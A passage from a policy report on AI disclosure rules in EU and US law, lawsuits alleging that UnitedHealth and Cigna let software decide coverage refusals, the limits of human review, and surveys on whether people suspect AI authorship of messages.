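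Even when the use of AI is obvious, other EU rules can require a firm to mention it. The Commission notes that in a paid service such as a virtual coach, the AI may be an essential characteristic that the seller has to disclose before the customer signs up.

### Agents must say whom they act for

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a table, answering letters or negotiating a contract. It often deals with people who never chose to use it. A landlord, for example, may get an email asking for a lower rent, written by an agent working for a tenant, a letting company or a rival landlord.

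According to the Commission, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person on whose behalf it acts, because people need to know where a message comes from, who authorised the agent and who is responsible for what it does. When a developer can't predict whom an agent will contact, as is often the case, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human, including one who represents a company. The agent must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

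Knowing the tenant's name is probably more useful to the landlord than knowing that an AI wrote the message. Once he knows that the message comes from the tenant, he can decide how to bargain, and he can hold the tenant to what the agent agreed. The rule gives him half of what this report calls intent disclosure. He learns whom the agent works for, but not that it has instructions to accept any rent under €1,400.

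The legal basis is thin, however. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the principal (the person an agent acts for) comes from the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts. Names are also easy to fake, and the Commission suggests that agents could use the EU's digital identity wallets to prove who sent them.

### What triggers a notice in American states

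American states have passed their own disclosure laws, which differ mainly in when they require a notice. Some require one only if people would otherwise be misled, while others require one regardless.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Systems covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Intent to mislead people about the bot's identity, so as to deceive them about what it says | Online bots that seek a sale or a vote | In force since 2019 |
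| California SB 243 | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | Companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Utah | A clear request from the customer; no request needed in high-risk licensed services | Generative AI in consumer transactions and licensed services | In force, amended in 2025 and 2026 |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer may be misled into thinking they are dealing with a human | Chatbots and other computer technology used in trade | In force since September 2025 |
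| New York companion law | None: notice is always due | AI companions | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| Washington companion law | None: notice is always due | Companion chatbots | Starts 1 January 2027 |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is so narrow that it adds little to ordinary deception law. A prosecutor has to prove that the bot's user meant to mislead people about its identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message, whereas the FTC doesn't need to prove intent. A helpdesk bot called Emma that gives accurate answers about refunds therefore complies with section 17941, however human it seems. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the section, but stalled in committee in August 2025.

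Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the test is whether a reasonable person would be misled, regardless of intent. Someone who suffers injury because an operator broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law covers only chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and excludes those that a business uses only for customer service, so it doesn't cover Emma either.

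When an operator knows a user is a child, the law requires a notice whatever the child believes. California is now replacing its provisions for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a statute signed on 10 September 2026 requires operators either to determine each user's age or to protect everyone as if they were children. Most of the statute's new duties begin in July 2027. The reasonable-person rule for adults remains in place.

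The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't. This resembles the FTC's test, but it omits materiality. A customer who wrongly thinks Emma is a person doesn't need to show that the mistake could have changed anything the customer did. Maine therefore falls between the two views, because silence is wrong only if it may mislead, but it is wrong even if the false belief makes no difference.

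By contrast, under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business in a consumer transaction must disclose its AI if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. "Am I talking to a real person?" would surely count, but "You sound like a robot, Emma" might not. The rule puts little burden on firms and gives a truthful answer to everyone who asks, but it doesn't help the people misled by a firm's silence, who never suspect they are talking to an AI. The Commission treats honestly answering whether a customer is talking to an AI as part of a provider's duty, in addition to the notice.

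Utah requires members of licensed occupations, such as many health professionals, to give a prominent notice in high-risk interactions, even if no one asks. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data and giving personal advice that someone might use to make a significant decision. Legislators narrowed these rules in 2025. Before that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, the duty to answer on request also applied to dealings between businesses and with employees. The Utah Code (2024) also required a notice whenever a client interacted with generative AI in a regulated service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utahs 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) records that lawmakers moved the act's automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027.

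### The twelve companion-chatbot laws

Twelve states, including New York and Washington, have laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington as taking effect in 2027. For Connecticut, a note by the law firm Wiley, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, gives 1 October 2026 instead. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) confirms 1 January 2027 for Oregon and Washington.

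Tobey and his co-authors write that all twelve laws require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to AI, although California's duty towards adults depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time, but those in five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All except Hawaii's make exceptions for business uses. Washington's law goes furthest on false claims, requiring providers to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human.

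These laws impose the strictest disclosure duty where people are probably least likely to mistake an AI for a human. Someone who downloads an app to create an AI girlfriend generally knows the girlfriend is an AI, while a customer asking about a lost parcel may not know whether a person or an AI is replying. If the notice were meant only to correct mistakes, the strictest duty would make more sense in customer service.

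The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that legislators want notices not only to prevent deception but also to curb excessive use, by reminding people, especially children, that they are talking to a machine. Lawsuits alleging that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves drew much of the attention to these products. Reminders make sense only if people can know they are talking to a machine and still lose sight of it during a long conversation. The FTC's test does little for such users, because they start with no false belief that a regulator could measure.

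### Does a notice compel speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right not to speak, and businesses invoke it to challenge laws that make them carry government messages. On 13 November 2026 NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued New York over a law requiring social media services to show mental health warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of forcing services to act as its "mouthpieces". According to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, a similar law in Colorado is already under an injunction. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, objects to California's version because it makes platforms deliver "subjective government warnings".

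New York's and California's social media laws don't concern AI notices, but the contrast with them helps supporters of disclosure. California's label would have a platform tell users that social media "has not been proven safe for young users", a judgement that platforms dispute. "You are chatting with an AI system" is a plain fact that the firm knows better than anyone.

American courts review rules that require factual notices more leniently. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising, as long as the rule reasonably relates to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Maine's law fits this standard well because it requires disclosure only where a customer may be misled.

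A disclosure law is more vulnerable to legal challenge when it rests only on people's entitlement to know. In the 1990s Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, arguing that consumers wanted to know. A federal appeals court blocked the law in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), holding that consumer curiosity alone could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. But in *American Meat Institute v. US Department of Agriculture* (2014), another appeals court upheld labels giving the countries where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, without requiring proof that shoppers were being deceived.

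The milk case applies more closely to disclosing that AI wrote a text than to disclosing that a customer is talking to a program. A product description reads the same whoever wrote it, and a seller could argue that its origin, like the hormone, is only a matter of curiosity. A conversation with a program differs from one with a person in ways that matter to many people, such as whether anyone at the firm has heard their complaint. A state that wanted to require identity notices everywhere would therefore do better to argue mainly from deception and the risks to vulnerable users than from a right to know.

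The Commission's rule for agents would meet more resistance in the United States if it applied to political messages. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. A duty to name the principal would take away the sender's anonymity, whereas a notice that the message comes from a bot would leave it intact.

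### The burden on harmless uses

Another objection is that general disclosure duties cover harmless uses. A customer who asks a chatbot when a shop closes gains nothing from learning that the answer came from AI. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection to a bill that would have required employers to notify workers before using automated decision systems and again after a decision. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) reports that he vetoed the bill, calling its notice requirements "unfocused" and citing overly broad restrictions. In the same month, he signed SB 243, which includes a notice requirement for companion chatbots.

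Supporters can answer that a notice in a chat window is a very small burden. Under Article 50(1) the vendor builds it once for all its customers, and the Commission says a single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The rule also doesn't cover the background tools that firms would find hardest to list. The customer who wanted the closing time loses about a second, and nobody has to decide which conversations are serious enough to need a notice. That decision would be hard to make in advance, because a chat about opening hours can turn into one about a disputed bill.

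The answer is weaker for notices about AI that people don't see. An employer or insurer may use dozens of such tools, each with a small effect on the decision, and a worker or policyholder would learn little from a list of them about why the decision went against her.

Utah's lighter rule may save firms less than it seems to. The state exempts a business from enforcement if its AI says it is AI at the start and throughout the interaction. A vendor that also sells in Maine or the EU has to build a notice anyway, and showing it in Utah too is probably cheaper than training a chatbot to recognise every way of asking whether it is human.

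## The human review matters more than the notice

Adding a notice to a chat window costs a vendor almost nothing, while having a doctor read a file costs money every time. People who put human review first worry that firms will add the notice and spend less on doctors. Telling a policyholder that no doctor has looked at her refused claim is honest and may help her complain, but it doesn't give her a review. On this view, the law should require the review, or at least hold firms to it when they promise one.

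Two American health insurers told members in their plan documents that doctors or clinical staff would make certain decisions. Members have sued both insurers, alleging that software made those decisions instead. Neither case has reached trial, and no court has found that either insurer let software decide.

### The promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents

Gene Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that he entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that his plan did not pay for the services he received after it refused further coverage. He has since died. His estate and other members or their families are suing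 the company in Minnesota over refusals to cover post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury).

The case is about a program called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of doctors' judgement, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who deviated from it. UnitedHealth denies this.

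They also allege that more than 90% of the company's refusals fail on appeal, which UnitedHealth disputes too. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes social media posts that recast this as an AI with a "90% error rate". Even if the allegation is true, it covers only appealed refusals. Members with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show how often the company's refusals are wrong overall.

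In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025), Judge John Tunheim decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiffs a remedy.

UnitedHealth argued that the members had sued too early because none of them had finished Medicare's four-level appeals process, which is normally required before going to court. Tunheim excused them. According to the complaint, the company sent a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and it paid the few claims that got close to the last level, so nobody could finish. Some patients had also gone without care and got worse, which a later payment could not fix.

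The company's other argument defeated most of the case. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards displace state law on Medicare Advantage plans, which lawyers call preemption. Tunheim therefore asked whether deciding each of the seven claims would mean judging something that Medicare already regulates.

| Claim | What the court would have to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract, and of the implied duty of good faith | Whether UnitedHealth kept to its own documents | May proceed |
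| Unjust enrichment | Which medical payments UnitedHealth owed | Dismissed |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the refusals, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable | Dismissed |
| Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Whether UnitedHealth used reasonable standards to evaluate claims | Dismissed |

The two contract claims survived because of a sentence in the plan documents: "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The documents did not mention AI. A court can ask whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding what Medicare covers or how an insurer should evaluate claims.

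The members can therefore argue that UnitedHealth told them people would decide, but not that it is unreasonable to let software decide. That is a narrow basis for a right to human review, and an insurer could remove it by rewriting its plan documents. Its advantage over deception law is that people can generally enforce a contract term they never read, so the members should not need a survey showing what they believed about who handled their claims.

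### Whether UnitedHealth's doctors decided

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest answer in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on statements from the company's own staff. Its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages post-acute care, employs about 2,000 nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals as care coordinators, who may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. These are licensed doctors with eight to twelve weeks of company training, and each is supposed to review the patient's clinical information individually. UnitedHealth maintains that only these doctors refuse coverage and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so.

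On this account, nH Predict helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care in time. Coordinators also use it to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs to be in a nursing facility, although they set the final schedule. Suppose the program forecasts a stay of 17 days and a coordinator schedules a check for day 16. A doctor who refuses further coverage that day may never have seen the forecast, even though it determined when he was asked. He has probably still made the decision in the sense the plan documents promise. That would be much harder to argue if, as the plaintiffs allege, he knew he would lose his job for departing from the forecast.

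The dispute is therefore partly about how freely the doctors could decide, and UnitedHealth holds the evidence on that. The company wanted to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the process because she thought the facts and the law were too entangled, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025).

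Six months later, Elkins settled what the company had to hand over in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The list includes:

- policies for assessing claims at skilled nursing facilities, back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict for its members
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
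- projected savings on post-acute claims from buying naviHealth
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
- records of the company's internal AI Review Board concerning nH Predict

UnitedHealth does not have to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. This hurts the plaintiffs less than it might seem, because only personnel records and emails could show what happened to a doctor who allowed 30 days when the program predicted 17. According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the company must also identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in refusing coverage to 300 potential class members.

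Elkins justified the early start date partly by citing a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to look at the records, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. Doctors applying stricter criteria could also have caused it, and UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time. Elkins expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

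In September 2026 the case was still some way from being decided. UnitedHealth's latest formal answer adds a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence is aimed at the plaintiffs' theory of their losses. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that members paid premiums for the promised review and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. Elkins allowed the new defence and, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on 18 September. No judge has yet decided whether the members can sue as a class. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint planning document,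 the plaintiffs proposed to be ready for trial in September 2027, while UnitedHealth contended that the claims should not go to trial.

The notice "We use AI in handling claims" would have been true whether UnitedHealth's account or the members' was correct, so it would not have settled their dispute.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim

The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a California case, allege that a system called PxDx lets Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches of hundreds or thousands when a treatment doesn't match preset criteria. They also allege that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims without opening patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

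Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that the plaintiffs allege in their own complaint that doctors use PxDx to refuse claims, which means a medical director makes each decision.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courts often defer to the way an employer health plan's administrators interpret its terms, and Drozd assumed that he owed Cigna that deference. He still held that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because, he wrote, that reading conflicts with the plan's plain language.

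He applied the same reasoning to a California statute under which only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He thought a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Both rulings concern what the wording requires. The claim that Cigna's doctors took 1.2 seconds remains an allegation.

Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not pointed to plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. But he let some of the plaintiffs pursue the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plan by handing decisions to PxDx. If they win, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims. So a member can have a right to a doctor's decision before she has shown any right to the money, which is very close to what supporters of human review want.

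Drozd did resolve one disputed fact in Cigna's favour, finding that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for those three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. The three therefore could not sue over the use of PxDx, although Drozd allowed them to amend their complaint. Kisting-Leung had by then spent more than a year and a half in a lawsuit about a system that, on the evidence, never reviewed her claim. Her case counts against the view that the notice hardly matters, because a right to human review is hard to use if people cannot tell whether they got one.

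Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did get a notice, in a 2016 refusal letter that mentioned PxDx, but it did not get a doctor to read his file. He says he learned only from a 2023 ProPublica article that Cigna was using PxDx to review claims. Drozd ruled that two of his legal claims came too late, and that he could not excuse the delay by saying he hadn't known, because the letter had mentioned PxDx. A third survived because its time limit depends on what Rentsch actually knew.

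Cigna has also said publicly that PxDx is simple sorting technology and not AI. If so, a law requiring notice of AI might not apply to it, but a promise that a medical director will decide applies whatever the software is. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask to sue as a class. Cigna's response is due on 23 December, and the plaintiffs' reply is due in February 2027.

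### What counts as real review

Drozd's ruling deals with an extreme case. A doctor who approves a batch without opening any file has not reviewed it, but most reviewers do more than that without redoing the work from scratch. European law has gone further in describing what counts as review.

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, as the European Commission reads it, a publisher may leave the AI label off a text that informs the public if a competent person has examined its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. Comparing a news summary with the reporter's article and correcting the date of the council vote counts as review, but only fixing a comma doesn't, however long it takes.

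Examining the text makes errors less likely, and editorial responsibility means that someone has to answer for any that get through. A publisher must meet both conditions to drop the label. It can't pass responsibility for errors to its software supplier, and accepting legal responsibility isn't enough if nobody read the text.

The Commission takes a similar approach to private messages, so the clinic owes no notice under the chatbot rule if its doctor has properly reviewed the reply. In both situations, EU law accepts review in place of notice. This is most of what supporters of human review ask for, except that the firm chooses between the two, so a newspaper that prefers not to pay an editor can print the label instead.

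These exceptions depend on what happened inside the firm, whereas anyone can assess the exception for obvious AI by looking at the chat window. A publisher that expects questions from a regulator would be wise to record who checked the text, what they compared it with, and what they changed.

Neither rule is likely to help the insurer's policyholder. In Europe, she has a better argument under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention.

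Firms used to argue that a decision wasn't solely automated because an employee made the final call. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder to argue in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored loan applicants, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an estimate like nH Predict's could count as the decision if doctors nearly always followed it, even though a doctor signed each refusal.

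That makes the power to disagree as important as the time spent reading. A reviewer who has to follow the software's recommendation hasn't usefully reviewed a file, even if she studies it for an hour. Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's reviewers had no real freedom to disagree, while the Cigna plaintiffs allege that the doctors never looked at the files. A rule that required only a minimum reading time would not address the problem alleged at UnitedHealth.

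### Laws that require a person

California requires a person to make some insurance decisions, whether or not the insurer has promised human review. Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025 and covers insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Insurers may not let the software refuse, delay or change care on that ground. Only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

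The older California statute in the Cigna case already reserved these refusals for licensed professionals. SB 1120 also specifies what they must consider, which makes it harder to argue that pressing a button is enough. It also forbids software to base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs say nH Predict did something close to that.

Even so, a Californian with a Medicare Advantage plan probably can't rely on SB 1120. Tunheim dismissed the claims under three state statutes because Medicare already regulates how these plans make coverage decisions, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a state law about who makes them. State insurance law also largely doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance. Drozd held that the older statute can apply to employer plans that buy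 insurance, because that statute regulates insurance and so falls within an exception to federal preemption. SB 1120 therefore gives the most protection to people whose insurance the state regulates.

Legislators can also write a time into the law, as California did with the 15-minute rule in AB 1609, signed in September 2026 and taking effect in January 2027. A regulator can check compliance with a time rule much more easily than the quality of someone's attention. But if a law limits how long customers wait to reach a person, a firm can comply by hiring people who answer quickly and have no power to give a refund. If it sets a minimum time for reading a file, a reviewer can leave the file open while doing something else, and easy cases take longer than they need to.

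### Slow, costly or a rubber stamp

Human review can take a lot of time. The table applies different reading times to the 300,000 refusals alleged in the Cigna case, assuming a full-time doctor works about 333 hours in two months.

| Time per file | Doctors' time in total | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (alleged) | 100 hours | Less than one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 15 |
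| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | 150 |

If a doctor costs the insurer $150 an hour, a ten-minute review adds $25 to each claim. That is trivial when the insurer is refusing weeks in a nursing home, but it might be a good part of the price of a cheap blood test, and members would eventually pay for it in their premiums. Review also takes time, and a backlog can leave patients in hospital waiting longer for approval.

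Supporters can considerably reduce the cost of human review by requiring it only for refusals, since few patients object to a quick automated approval. SB 1120 works this way, and so, by UnitedHealth's account, does naviHealth, where coordinators may approve care but only doctors may refuse it. Insurers can then automate easy approvals and spend doctors' time on the rest. They also have a reason not to let software recommend refusals too freely, because each one takes a doctor's time, but that incentive disappears if the doctor spends only 1.2 seconds on it.

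Rubber-stamping is a harder problem, because reviewers can defer to software without being lazy or afraid. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%. The radiologists were specialists who looked at every image and were free to disagree. Reading an insurance file is a different task, but there is no obvious reason to expect insurers' doctors to resist wrong suggestions much better.

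In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because someone is nominally in charge. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show that any proposed oversight works.

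His criticism is strong against a rule that only requires a person in the process, but weaker against a rule that the review must change outcomes when the software is wrong, because a firm can test whether it does. Suppose an insurer's software marks 1,000 claims for refusal, and a supervisor secretly adds 50 test claims that plainly qualify for coverage. If the doctors approve 45 of the 50, they are catching 90% of the plain mistakes. If they approve only five, the review is nearly useless, however long they spend on each file. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

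A test like this works only for clear mistakes, since doctors may reasonably disagree about less clear cases. It could also show that software judges claims more accurately than the doctors do, in which case adding a doctor might produce more wrong refusals. Supporters of human review could still defend a right to appeal to a person, who can hear facts missing from the file, such as that the patient lives alone on the third floor. But they would have a much weaker case for making a doctor sign every refusal.

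## What people assume about human involvement

The members suing UnitedHealth and Cigna can point to a written promise that a doctor would decide. Most people who get a message have no such promise, so whether a firm misleads them by not disclosing AI use depends on what they assume about human involvement.

### Few people suspect AI in an ordinary message

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults in November 2024 to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. In different versions, Alex was thanking a friend, applying for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or commenting on a colleague's project. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They told one group that Alex had written the email word by word, another that a chatbot had generated all of it, and a third that it could be either. They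 told the fourth group nothing about who wrote it, and neither the recruitment notice nor the instructions mentioned AI.

Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that zero is the average.

| What participants knew | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
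| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated the email | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing rated Alex as highly as people who knew that Alex had written the email. To estimate how much suspicion a rating implies, Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader's rating is a mixture of the "human" and "AI" ratings, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For the group that heard it could be either, this gives

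(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19,

so on average they put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%. The same sum for the people who knew nothing comes out slightly below zero. Even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error, where they rated Alex 0.08 below the "human" group, it gives only 6%. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

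The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and different messages, including an apology for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports the same result in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*. Molnar, summarising both experiments for The Conversation, adds that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who never used it.

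Both experiments used imaginary messages written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and all the participants were American. They also measured a lack of suspicion, which is not quite the same as believing that a person wrote the message, since a reader may never wonder who wrote it.

Patients reacted similarly to messages from a clinic. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a volunteer patient panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina between October and December 2023. Of 2,511 members, 1,455 answered. Each received up to three imaginary exchanges over three weeks, about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. The researchers varied whether doctors or a ChatGPT model had written the reply and, separately, whether a notice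 credited a person, credited AI or was missing. Across the three topics, this made 18 versions, some with a false notice.

Patients preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. On a five-point scale, those replies scored 0.30 higher for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for patients felt. The notice had a smaller effect. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the notice credited AI than when it credited a person, and 0.09 lower than when there was no notice. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between crediting a person and giving no notice, and the seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the effect of the notices.

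From this, Cavalier and colleagues tentatively infer that patients may assume a human author unless told otherwise. Their data are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they didn't ask patients who they thought had written the reply. Zhu and Molnar's formula, applied to these results, puts the average suspicion of AI at roughly 30%, since replies with no notice scored about 0.04 points below those labeled human, out of a 0.13-point gap between the human and AI labels. But with differences this small, the true figure could be close to zero or well over half. The respondents were also older and better educated than the panel members who didn't answer, and the survey took place in late 2023, only about a year after ChatGPT's launch. The email experiments support the inference better, because the gap between their "human" and "AI" ratings was wide enough to show where emails with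 no disclosure fell relative to the two.

### Knowing that AI is common

People can believe that AI use is common without suspecting it in a particular message. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. Of these, 51% thought that news media use generative AI always or often, but only about 15% said they always or often come across an unlabelled story and suspect that AI helped to make it. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, participants estimated on average that 32% of Americans, but only 25% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, use AI at least weekly to write or edit messages, yet they still didn't rate Alex lower.

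A survey in which most people say that companies use AI is weak evidence of what a customer assumed when she opened a particular letter, though a firm might cite one to defend not disclosing its AI use. The Pew figures on health care are more relevant because respondents were thinking of their own providers. Only 16% said those providers had used AI in their care.

### Whether anyone checked

Readers who expect newsrooms to use AI may still expect an editor to check its work. On average, 33% of respondents in the 2025 survey thought that human editors always or often check AI outputs before publishing them. Another 31% said "sometimes" and 17% did not know. The share who said "always" or "often" was also about a third in the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey of the same countries, though it changed within some countries.

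| Country | Thought editors always or often check, 2025 | Change since 2024, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 44% | +3 |
| Japan | 42% | +3 |
| Denmark | 36% | +6 |
| France | 27% | No clear change |
| United States | 27% | −3 |
| United Kingdom | 25% | No clear change |

The institute treats differences of two points or less as probably meaningless, and the three-point changes only just exceed that threshold. The institute suggests that Denmark's rise may reflect Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI.

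Answers varied much more with trust in the news. Among people who strongly trust the news in their country, 57% thought editors regularly check AI outputs, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. Few respondents have seen inside a newsroom, so many were probably expressing their opinion of journalists in general. Trust doesn't explain everything, because in 2024 Danes were about as doubtful as Britons despite trusting the news much more.

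The institute appears not to have repeated the six-country survey in 2026. Its separate annual report on news, which covers 48 markets, found that trust in news was 37%, the lowest since measurements began in 2015, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Belief in checking may also have fallen if it follows trust.

Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of computer scientists measured what people assume about checking in a different way. For each task, the researchers described authors who checked AI closely or loosely, and also asked about the task without mentioning human involvement, so respondents had to make their own assumptions. Compared with the ratings when human involvement wasn't mentioned, loose checking raised the perceived need for disclosure by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and close checking lowered it by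 0.44. Respondents had therefore assumed a level of checking about halfway between the two.

When the level of human checking was not specified, the median rating for data analysis was much nearer to the median for close checking than to the one for loose checking, which suggests that respondents assumed careful checking. For generating ideas and designing research, it was nearer to the median for loose checking. A notice that mentions only AI leaves readers to guess how much a person did, and their guesses seem to vary by task.

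### What makes readers suspicious

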